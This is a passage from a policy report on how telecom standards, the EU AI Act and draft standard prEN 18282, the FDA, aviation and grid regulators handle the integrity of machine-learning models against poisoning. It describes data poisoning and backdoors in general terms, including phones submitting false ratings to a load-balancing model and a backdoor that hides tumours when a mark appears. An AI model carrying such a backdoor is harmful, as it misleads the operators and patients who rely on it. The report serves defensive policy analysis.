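| Protection | Must the operator use it? | Operators using it |
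|---|---|---|
| Integrity of signalling | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Encryption of signalling with the base station | no | 3 of 3 |
| Encryption of signalling with the core network | no | 1 of 3 |
| Encryption of user data | no | 1 of 3 |
| Integrity of user data | no | none |

All three operators used the mandatory protection, but their use of the optional ones ranged from universal to nonexistent. This is probably the best available evidence against the prediction that implementers protect well when free to choose, because it compares mandatory and optional features in the same networks. However, it covers only three operators in one city. The phone, a Samsung S20, also came out before 3GPP required support for integrity protection at the full data rate, so the operators may have had a practical reason to leave it off.

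A study of Spain seems to point the same way but is weaker evidence. Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2023), in *European 5G Security in the Wild*, measured two operators' networks in six cities. Encryption of user data was optional but on almost everywhere, while integrity protection was completely missing. But all these networks combined 5G radio with a 4G core, and according to a 3GPP draft report from 2020, integrity protection wasn't available for that combination, so the operators may have been unable to turn it on.

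More recent measurements show how widely operators can differ when a standard leaves them a choice. A network gives each phone a temporary identifier and replaces it from time to time so that an eavesdropper can't follow the subscriber. A new identifier that is close to the old one gives little protection. 3GPP proposes stronger ways to generate these identifiers but leaves them optional. *5G-Shark* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial operators, using 3,742 identifiers collected from the researchers' own test phones and SIM cards. The researchers could link 96% of consecutive identifiers on one operator's full 5G network, about half on another's, and 7% on the third operator's network, which still used a 4G core.

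The third operator's identifiers were about as unpredictable as random numbers, so some implementers protect subscribers well without being required to. Its subscribers would have had no easy way to know that, or that another operator's identifiers were so predictable. An operator that buys a model faces the same problem of hidden quality. The audit did not cover integrity protection, so operators may have enabled it more widely since 2022.

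A mandate doesn't guarantee use either. *Fact-Checking 5G Security*, which covers networks in Europe and North America, reports that full 5G networks lacked some mandatory measures, such as replacing the temporary identifier after the network pages a phone. Nie and colleagues suggest that companies may skip even mandatory provisions because of cost, performance or compatibility.

### Whether cost explains the choice

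Operators worried that integrity protection would slow connections and drain batteries. Heijligenberg, Knips and colleagues (2023), in *BigMac*, measured the slowdown with a commercial-grade test network and two phones. On an ordinary laptop processor, the slowest of three standard algorithms took about 0.85 milliseconds to protect the largest possible packet, compared with about 36 milliseconds for a round trip on a public network. On the test network, protection added a small but noticeable delay with every algorithm they used and did not clearly reduce download speeds. They couldn't separate its effect on the battery from that of the phone's other activity.

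An operator that wants tamper protection also saves little time by leaving encryption off. *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (2026) compared integrity protection with and without encryption and found no measurable advantage in using integrity protection alone.

These results suggest that operators' fears about speed were exaggerated, although a small delay multiplied across a national network could still matter to some of them. Protecting models could require more computation. Checking a signature when a model loads takes very little, but the voting defence described earlier requires 250 models instead of one. An operator might sensibly decline the voting defence for that reason, but would find it harder to justify not checking signatures.

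The history of user data is therefore a good guide to file integrity, where the protection adds little overhead, is well understood and is easy to test. It is a poorer guide to behavioural integrity, because a message authentication code would not stop the modified handsets in the stadium example. 3GPP had to decide whether to require a reliable solution that already existed for user data, but nobody yet has an equally reliable solution for poisoning.

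### A mandatory cipher that took years to remove

A5/2 is a good example for people who warn about outdated mandates. It was an encryption algorithm for GSM, the second generation of mobile networks. According to *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010), its designers worked in secret in the late 1980s and deliberately made it weaker than A5/1, another GSM algorithm, so that companies could sell equipment to the Eastern Bloc. The standards then required phones from GSM's second phase to support A5/1, A5/2 and a mode with no encryption.

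By 1999 cryptographers expected that someone could break A5/2 in real time, and in August 2003 three researchers published a practical attack. It endangered even subscribers whose operators used the stronger cipher, A5/1, because their phones also supported A5/2 and GSM generated the same key for both. An attacker could pose as the network, tell the phone to use A5/2, recover the key and then decrypt traffic that A5/1 had protected.

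In May 2004 SA3 asked other groups to remove the requirement. Its letter, 3GPP's *LS on removal of A5/2 from handsets* (2004), warned of fraud, eavesdropping and false billing. GSMA's security group proposed withdrawal the same month. Yet 3GPP did not prohibit the cipher in new phones until July 2007, almost four years after the attack. The open-source telecom project Osmocom compiled a timeline from 3GPP's meeting records, *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, which shows several reasons for the delay.

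A phone without the A5/2 cipher would have no encryption on a network that offered nothing better, and upgrading such a network meant changing its base stations. In July 2006 some manufacturers were still reluctant to remove A5/2 because operators used it, mainly in North America. GSMA replied that A5/2 was no better than no encryption, so operators had no good reason to demand it. But some people worried that phones would display a warning about unencrypted calls and alarm customers.

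SA3 also did not know how many operators relied only on A5/2, because those operators did not take part in standards work. The companies that write the rules could likewise be unaware of a small operator that used an outdated model defence.

The same records also weaken the case against mandates, because a requirement to add a better cipher was carried out even more slowly. The specification for a stronger algorithm, A5/3, came out in May 2002, and 3GPP later made support for it mandatory in new phones. In May 2007 GSMA complained that there was "virtually no support" for it, and in January 2009 the industry was still discussing tests for it. By contrast, the industry had changed its test procedures for the removal of A5/2 by mid-2007. The comparison involves only two ciphers, but it fits the earlier finding that a requirement without a test is easy to ignore.

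A data filter inside one vendor's load-balancing product would be easier to replace than A5/2, because a software update would be enough. The comparison with A5/2 is closer for anything that passes between products. If 3GPP required every base station to accept a particular signature algorithm and cryptographers later broke it, an attacker could forge signatures with that algorithm even if most vendors had moved to a better one. GSMA learned from A5/2 and in 2009 began work on requiring network equipment to accept new security algorithms by software update alone, which would help here.

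### Password changes

Regular password changes became outdated without any such technical dependence. For years, security guidance told organisations to make staff choose a new password every few months, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. People responded by making small, predictable changes. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied more than 7,700 former university accounts. When they knew an account's earlier password, they could guess the next one within five tries 17% of the time.

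The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reversed the advice in 2017, when its *Digital Identity Guidelines* said that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes unless there was evidence that a password had leaked. The 2025 revision strengthened this to "shall not". The recommendation came seven years after that study, and the prohibition came eight years after the recommendation.

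Organisations were probably slow to drop regular password changes because other rules and audit checklists had copied the requirement. Incompatible equipment can't explain the delay, since an organisation could have dropped the changes in an afternoon. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, long required a change every 90 days, and its 2024 edition still accepts this as one way to protect an account that has only a password. A security manager who followed NIST's new advice might fail another organisation's audit, but was unlikely to be blamed for keeping the old rule. Staff had to put up with the inconvenience and had no say in either rule.

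A model defence could become entrenched in the same way. If a standard required one rating per phone, operators could copy that limit into their contracts and regulators into their guidance. Those copies would then hinder a better technique that used several ratings, even after 3GPP had changed the standard. The password rule required a particular method. Requiring an outcome instead, such as stolen passwords quickly ceasing to work, would have aged better because organisations could have met it by watching for leaks. But an outcome requirement can also become outdated if attackers find a kind of false data that its test doesn't include.

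### What model developers do now

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, based on interviews with 28 organisations. Poisoning was the attack that worried them most, but 25 of the 28 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The field has changed a great deal since then, so these findings don't describe current practice.

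Public model hubs make current behaviour easier to observe. Many developers have long stored models in a Python format called pickle, which can run hidden code on the computer of anyone who opens the file. Safer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and basic descriptions, which protects the computer but does nothing about poisoned weights. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, still used pickle. That is a large share given that safer formats are free and well known, although some of those models may also have been available in one.

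*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) compared Hugging Face with three repositories of ordinary software. Developers signed nearly everything on Maven Central, a Java repository that requires signatures, and very little on Hugging Face, which does not require them. The researchers also tracked signing over time and concluded that a repository's policy influenced it much more than news of attacks did. These findings support a mandate for file integrity quite directly, because they concern the same protection and include machine-learning models among the files studied.

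Voluntary signing has become easier since that study because publishers can now use the common signing format released in June 2025. Large companies such as Nvidia have begun to sign the models they publish. But the gaps described earlier, partial signing and poorly documented conversions, remain.

It is unclear how far these habits apply to telecom vendors. Many of the people who upload models to a public hub are students or hobbyists with no customers to protect, whereas Ericsson and Nokia sell to operators who can ask questions. But a hub's users can at least see whether a file is signed, while an operator can't see whether a vendor filtered its training data, so vendors may face even less pressure to protect behavioural integrity.

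### How fast standards and defences change

A mandate is more likely to become outdated if attacks change faster than the body that wrote it can respond. The periods below measure different things, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the difference in speed.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 3GPP moves from Release 15 to Release 16 | about two years |
| 3GPP requires full-rate integrity protection after the aLTEr attack | about two years |
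| ETSI turns its AI security specification into a European Standard | eight months |
| The GSM industry prohibits A5/2 in new phones after the 2003 attack | almost four years |
| Researchers break most of a set of newly accepted model defences | days |

The last row refers to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. It defeated six completely and a seventh partly, and appeared about three months before the conference. If 3GPP had written one of those seven into a release, the defence would have been broken long before the first product reached a customer. The defences were meant to stop altered inputs, not poisoned training data, but backdoor scanners have had similar trouble with attackers who know how the scanners work.

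ETSI finished the standard in eight months, from April to December 2025, which is fast for a European Standard. However, it changed little of the text, and by then 19 months had passed since the UK government published the draft code behind it. ETSI could move quickly partly because the provisions name few techniques, which gave national bodies less to dispute. A standard with specific error limits for load balancing would probably take longer to agree.

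Some protections last longer than others. The SHA-256 hash function dates from 2001, and developers still use it to sign models. The proof behind the 2020 voting defence should last too. Scanners and data filters are much more likely to need replacing within a year or two. So a two-year release cycle is fast enough for a rule on signatures, or for the message fields that carry them, but too slow for a list of current poisoning attacks.

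3GPP could put such a list in its security tests, which it can correct between releases. The 2025 draft corrections to the NWDAF tests came only a month after GSMA's comments. SA3 would still have to agree on each new attack, and operators would have to ask vendors to retest products they had already bought.

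## How European law relies on standards for AI security

A late standard can delay an EU law. In July 2026 the EU postponed its security requirements for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards bodies had not finished the standards that explain how to meet them.

### How the law and the standard divide the work

Since the 1980s, the European Parliament and the Council have regulated many products by writing short essential requirements into law and leaving the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has cited, authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A company can use its own method instead, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law, and an authority might disagree.

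The legal duty therefore remains even if a harmonised standard omits poisoning, whereas a vendor has no duty under 3GPP's rules if 3GPP writes nothing about it. The company first decides what the legal duty requires when it designs the product. An outside assessor may decide next, if the law requires one, and a regulator or court decides if there is a dispute. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2016, in a case about building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it can interpret them.

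A gap in the standards can also cost a manufacturer money. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. The Commission can write common specifications itself. If neither covered poisoning, the manufacturer would have to pay an outside assessor.

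### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names data poisoning and model poisoning, along with evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must "where appropriate" take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these threats.

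Suppose a mobile operator runs its 5G core in a data centre where a model decides when to raise the fire alarm. While the model is in training, an intruder tampers with one smoke sensor for several months, and the model learns to treat smoke near one row of servers as normal. Article 15 makes the provider responsible for guarding against this, but it doesn't specify how many false readings the model must tolerate, or whether discarding unusual readings is enough. Two engineers could therefore follow the article in good faith and build systems with very different levels of protection.

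The words "unauthorised third parties" also leave out one of the hardest cases, a provider that plants a backdoor in its own model. In Goldwasser and colleagues' loan example, the company that trained the model did this. Other laws, including those on fraud, might apply, but Article 15's duty on poisoning mainly concerns attacks from outside.

### Which network models count as high-risk

A model can count as high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret this narrowly, requiring that the model directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure to prevent harm to people or property. A member state must also have identified the company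 using the model as critical under a separate EU directive. Public mobile networks are eligible, but a state must still identify the particular operator.

The Commission cites an AI system that predicts network load as an example that is not high-risk, and it treats systems that optimise a network the same way. The table applies the Commission's reasoning to models that a mobile operator might use, assuming that the state has identified the operator as critical.

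| Model | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the fire alarm in a data centre | high-risk | The Commission uses this example for cloud computing centres. |
| Detects intruders in the network | not high-risk | It serves only cybersecurity, which the Commission distinguishes from safety. |
| Predicts the load of each cell | not high-risk | The Commission names this example. |
| Moves phones between cells to balance load | probably not high-risk | It optimises performance, though a failure could block calls. |
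| Switches off cells to save energy | probably not high-risk | It cuts costs, with the same risk to calls. |
| Looks for worn parts on masts | uncertain | The Commission counts detecting worn parts as a safety function, but excludes some maintenance tools that are only one safeguard among several. |

Whether load balancing is high-risk is less settled than the guidelines suggest. The Commission treats a model that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk because its failure could cause crashes. A load-balancing model also directs live network traffic, and if it failed during a match, someone in the stadium might be unable to call an ambulance.

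The July amendments give this argument some support. The European Parliament and Council excluded systems used solely for performance optimisation unrelated to safety, but added that a system is still a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety". In its draft, written two months earlier, the Commission had concentrated on whether the model itself performs a protective function.

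An operator could reply that the model's purpose is to improve service, and that a phone can often place an emergency call through another operator's network. The Commission does tell companies to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Load balancing probably falls outside the category, but the Commission says its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In mid-November, Legal 500's briefing *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft.

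Under the rule about critical operators, a vendor might not know whether its model will be high-risk in use, because an operator need not tell the vendor that the state has identified the operator as critical. The Commission says the operator can instead require compliance with the Act in its purchase contract without giving the reason. An operator could do the same for a load-balancing model that the Act doesn't cover, but only if it had the bargaining power.

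A model can also become high-risk through the product that contains it. Base stations and phones are radio equipment, which the Act lists among regulated products in Annex I. A model in one of these products is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the law on the product requires a third-party assessment. Since July 2026, an assessment required only because of radio spectrum or interference risks no longer counts. This probably excludes most models in base stations.

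McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category "a narrow gateway". Article 15 deals with poisoning more explicitly than 3GPP's specifications do, but it probably doesn't apply to the models that an attacker could most easily poison from a phone.

### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, *prEN 18282*, to support Article 15. It covers threats specific to AI and leaves ordinary cybersecurity to other standards. The draft went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. The catalogue entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, *naSRPS EN 18282* (2026), gives 6 July as the closing date. CEN and CENELEC expect to publish the standard in January 2027, but it will not create a presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

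The draft sets out a sequence of steps similar to the process requirements described earlier. For the fire-alarm model, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. The provider describes how and where the system operates and lists what needs protection, such as the training data and the weights.
2. It identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant. A sensor that a contractor can reach might be one.
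3. It chooses measures against each kind of attack. For both data poisoning and model poisoning, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the attack.
4. It tests the system, including its resistance to poisoning, and compares the results with acceptance criteria. A clause on "life cycle triggers" deals with when to test, which matters for a model that retrains.
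5. It documents the circumstances, risks, measures and tests.

CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a security goal. If the criteria are precise, two assessors should reach the same verdict on the fire alarm. But in the contents list, testing resistance to poisoning and acceptance criteria each take up less than a page. According to *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft's entry on the website of the German standards body DIN, the standard is not specific to any sector. So short a text is unlikely to set error limits for fire alarms, medical scanners and recruitment software alike. The criteria are more likely to tell the provider how to set and justify its own limit.

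The introduction to the draft also lets a provider use an alternative if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible because defences change quickly, but it gives part of the decision back to the provider. For critical infrastructure systems in Annex III, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an outsider might not read the justification until a regulator asks for it, perhaps after an attack.

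The draft defines model poisoning usefully more broadly than Article 15 does. The Act describes it as an attack on pre-trained components used in training. CEN and CENELEC also include tampering with a model's parameters, so their definition could cover altering the weights in a stored file as well as planting a backdoor before training.

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, covers some of the same topics, but following it creates no presumption of compliance with Article 15, because only CEN and CENELEC are writing their standard at the Commission's request to support the AI Act. Their draft has no normative references, so a company can conform to it without applying ETSI's standard. A careful provider could still reuse its threat analysis and test records for both. CEN and CENELEC also allow companies to apply their standard to systems that are not high-risk, so an operator could demand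 it for load balancing.

### When the duties start

The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by the end of April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date. *prEN 18282* reached the enquiry stage more than eight months after its own target of August 2025. *prEN 18286*, which covers how providers should manage quality, reached the same stage seven weeks late.

High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before.

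| Systems | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products in Annex I, including radio equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late standards and on member states' slow progress in setting up the authorities that would supervise the Act. Article 15 could legally have applied without a standard, but legislators judged that companies would face much higher costs if they had to work out compliance alone. That judgment supports the case for written requirements, but the delay also shows a danger in relying on them, since a committee that misses its deadline can leave the public without the legal protection.

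The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension if the standards are delayed again. If CEN and CENELEC publish *prEN 18282* in January 2027 as planned, the Commission will have less than 11 months to review and cite it before the duties begin for critical infrastructure.

The Act will not apply to a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Selling one unit in time is enough to qualify, so a vendor that sells a single fire-alarm system of a given type and model in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new duties.

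The exemption is hard to apply to a model that continues to learn. Retraining changes the weights but arguably not the design, so a system sold in 2027 might be retrained on poisoned data in 2029 and still be exempt. The amendments leave it unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law from 2024, is more relevant to load balancing because it applies whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Base stations, core network software and rApps sold to operators fit that description, even if they contain no model. Under the text as adopted, most of the Act's duties begin on 11 December 2027.

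Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, design it to suit those risks and deal with vulnerabilities that emerge later. They must also protect data, programs and settings from unauthorised changes. A stored model file surely falls within that duty, whether it counts as data or a program, so the law requires manufacturers to protect the file's integrity, which 3GPP's general security tests do not check.

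It is less clear how the Act applies to the stadium attack. Nobody alters the product without permission, because the phones send well-formed reports and the software trains on them as intended. A regulator could still argue that accepting ten ratings from one phone is a weakness the manufacturer should have found in its risk assessment. The manufacturer could answer that no standard required it to look for this. The Act would give the regulator a duty to enforce, but the two sides would still disagree about what that duty requires.

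The Act may not cover an operator's own retraining at all. Its duties fall mainly on companies that put products on the market, and an operator that trains a model for its own network doesn't sell it. National telecom security laws would have to cover that retraining instead.

If a high-risk AI system meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies only as far as the system's EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement that the product complies, covers those requirements. The rule comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the AI Act repeats it to make it easier to find.

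This saves a manufacturer from proving the same thing twice. However, a manufacturer could use a general cybersecurity standard that ignores poisoning and wrongly assume that it has satisfied Article 15. The condition about the declaration should prevent this if whoever checks the declaration asks for evidence on poisoning as well as on passwords and software updates.

### The dispute over delegation

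How much damage from a poisoned model is acceptable is partly a political question, and critics object to leaving it to private committees. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection to the Commission's original proposal in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in CEN and CENELEC, private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. The European Parliament has no veto over the standards, and consumer groups and charities have far less money than companies to spend on committee work.

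The two scholars were more concerned with discrimination, which is a less technical subject than poisoning, but the objection still applies. In the invented figures used earlier, protection saved the public six times as much as it saved the vendor. A committee mostly of vendors' employees could set too weak a limit in good faith, because its members would know the vendors' costs much better than the public's losses.

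Defenders of the system reply that legislators lack the expertise to write a poisoning test and could not amend a statute each time attackers found a new method. They add that the Commission decides which standards to request and reviews them before citing them. It can refuse to cite a weak standard, or it can write common specifications instead. National standards bodies, not individual companies, cast the deciding votes on standards the Commission has requested, under a rule the EU tightened in 2022.

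The point about expertise is convincing. The Commission's review is a weaker safeguard when time is short, since refusing *prEN 18282* in 2027 could leave companies without a standard when their duties begin. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) also announced that they could skip the final vote on AI standards that received a positive result at enquiry, and would leave comments from that stage for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary and stressed that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. But if *prEN 18282* takes this route, an operator that told the committee in June 2026 that the acceptance criteria were too vague might have to wait for a second edition to have its comment addressed.

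The available evidence on committee membership supports the critics' description. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half of the members of CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee came from companies or consultancies. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is not a neutral observer, and a head count doesn't show who wrote the clauses on poisoning. Many of the people who know how to test for poisoning also work for companies, so a committee without them would probably write a worse standard.

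The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has inquired into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the development of AI standards, as The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported in May 2026. On 27 November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve that transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She addressed the request to the Commission because the Ombudsman has no authority over private standards bodies.

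Outsiders also have to pay to read the draft, *prEN 18282*, whereas ETSI's standard is free. In a 2024 case about toys, the Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards, but *prEN 18282* is still a draft and nobody has cited it. Anyone can download 3GPP's working documents and see which company proposed a change, while CEN and CENELEC share their working groups' drafts only with members. A small company that disagreed with an acceptance criterion would therefore struggle to find out who had proposed it.

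## How medical devices, aviation and electricity divide the responsibility

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market if the manufacturer hasn't shown that it is secure. Ofcom can fine a UK telecoms operator over a poisoned load-balancing model, but it doesn't approve the model before the operator uses it. Aviation and electricity regulators have made other choices. The sectors differ in who sets the integrity requirement, how specific it is, who must produce the evidence, and who checks that evidence before and after a product goes into use.

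### Medical devices

Congress wrote the binding duties into section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, maintain processes that provide a "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity, and list the device's software components.

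FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) adds the detail, but it is guidance, and the agency explains that "should" marks a suggestion, not a requirement. Manufacturers still have good reason to follow it, because a manufacturer that ignores the guidance has to persuade the agency that wrote it to accept the device, whereas a vendor that ignores a "should" from 3GPP faces no such review by 3GPP. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption to resist a recently discovered threat. If the manufacturer can't supply adequate data, the agency would probably refuse the device.

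To protect file integrity, the FDA advises that a device should install only updates that pass a cryptographic check, confirm that its software and settings are authentic before running them, and normally refuse to revert to an older version. The FDA also warns that such checks verify the integrity of data but "do not verify data validity".

The FDA addresses poisoning in a separate January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, warning that attackers could insert false training data, plant backdoors during training or exploit flaws in pre-trained models. It asks manufacturers to describe each model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one. If they used a pre-trained model, they should explain how they obtained it and what data its developer used. Suggested defences include cleaning the data, looking for anomalies and training the model on simulated attacks.

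The draft sets no limit on how much damage a poisoned model may do. Its minimum security tests are fuzz testing, which 3GPP also applies to the NWDAF, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product. A device with a backdoored model could pass both. But the manufacturer should also explain why its tests suit the risks of its particular model, which gives a reviewer a reason to ask about poisoning.

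FDA reviewers seem to be asking manufacturers about model integrity. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions on data poisoning. Some of the questions concerned products with no internet connection and a single USB port. The firm advises manufacturers, so it has an interest in the subject, and it does not mention any refused submissions. The FDA has also added a report on machine-learning cybersecurity to its list of recognised standards, according to AAMI (2026), the medical instrumentation association that wrote it. AAMI chose a short consensus report over a full standard because the threats were developing quickly.

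The FDA has been slower to finish its own AI guidance, and put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

### Updating a medical model within agreed limits

A manufacturer that wants to retrain a model can ask the FDA to approve the changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled device* (2024) describes the first final guidance on such plans for AI, and Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the version that followed in August 2025. A hypothetical plan for software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays might work as follows.

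1. The manufacturer states that it will retrain the model every three months on new scans from hospitals, without changing the software's purpose.
2. It explains how it will check the scans, and promises to release a new version only if the model finds at least 92% of the tumours in a test set that its developers haven't seen.
3. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original application.
4. After each retraining, the manufacturer runs the test. If the model passes, the manufacturer releases it and tells users what has changed. If the model fails, the old version stays in use.
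5. A change outside the plan, such as reading a different type of scan, may need a new application.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that an approved device needs no further application for a change that follows its plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Ballard Spahr stresses that companies must make the changes exactly as planned.

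Suppose an attacker takes over one hospital's account and mislabels its scans. If the retrained model finds only 80% of the tumours, the test blocks it. But if the attacker plants a backdoor that hides tumours only when a small mark appears in the corner of a scan, the model might still find 93% and pass. The accuracy limit therefore protects patients from crude poisoning, but to stop a backdoor the manufacturer would have to rely on the data checks in step 2, and the FDA would have to insist on good ones.

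In its 2026 guidance, the FDA asks for less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Its examples include a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. Retraining fits that description, even though poisoned data would enter the model during retraining. The FDA takes the threat more seriously in its draft guidance on AI, but that draft isn't final.

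Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The draft also recommends watching for changes in the model's performance and for corrupted input data, such as missing values and duplicate records. But the agency generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that go through 510(k).

### Aviation

Aviation authorities approve the design of an aircraft before it can carry passengers, and they demand more evidence where a failure would do more harm. DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software, sets objectives such as testing every requirement and reviewing the code. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

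| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as a crash with many deaths | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| None | E | 0 | 0 |

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists seeing in poor visibility as one use of machine learning in aircraft. For example, a model might find a helipad in camera images. An error might be minor if the model only draws a box on a screen while the pilot looks out of the window. If the same model steers the helicopter down through fog, that error could be catastrophic, and the manufacturer would need far more evidence even though the model file is identical.

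Engineers who follow DO-178C are expected to trace the code back to written requirements. That doesn't work for a trained model, because no line of code specifies what a helipad looks like. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to deal with this. Its main standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. It would presumably scale its objectives by severity too, because it has to work alongside the existing rules. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026.

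The first version will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. A frozen model doesn't learn after approval, so its signature stays valid and nobody can poison it through the data it receives in flight. An attacker could still corrupt the helipad pictures that the manufacturer uses to train it.

The committee has been slower to address that kind of attack. In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) complained that the standards work covered unintentional errors but not deliberate attacks. The association called it imperative that the first edition include cybersecurity. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a separate report on information security for AI, still in draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. If the committee had met its June target,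 the main standard would have come out before the security report.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules for AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the first proposal, a general framework published that November for AI that assists people or works with them. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

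EASA's framework is more clearly linked to data poisoning than the joint standard is. EASA wrote it in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that contains Article 15, which names data poisoning. The agency also lists its information security regulation, Part-IS, among the rules the work affects. Part-IS requires aviation organisations to manage security risks that could endanger flights, so a company that buys labelled pictures from a contractor would have reason to ask who could have altered them.

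### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes compulsory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its security standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), bind the companies that own and run the grid, and it is up to those companies to pass requirements on to suppliers by contract. No regulator approves a utility's software before it goes into use. Auditors check compliance afterwards, and a US utility that breaks a standard can face a penalty of more than $1 million a day.

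According to Energy Central, a website for the power industry, almost all the CIP standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. Whether a model counts as a protected asset therefore depends on definitions written for ordinary computers. NERC defines a cyber asset as a programmable electronic device, "including the hardware, software, and data" in it. If a control-room server is a protected asset, a model stored on it is part of that asset, whether the file counts as software or data.

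The server itself qualifies mainly if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes models that improve forecasts and models that advise operators in real time. A model that adjusts voltage from moment to moment would probably meet the 15-minute test. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand might not, but the utility would still have to protect the model's server if it shared a network with critical equipment.

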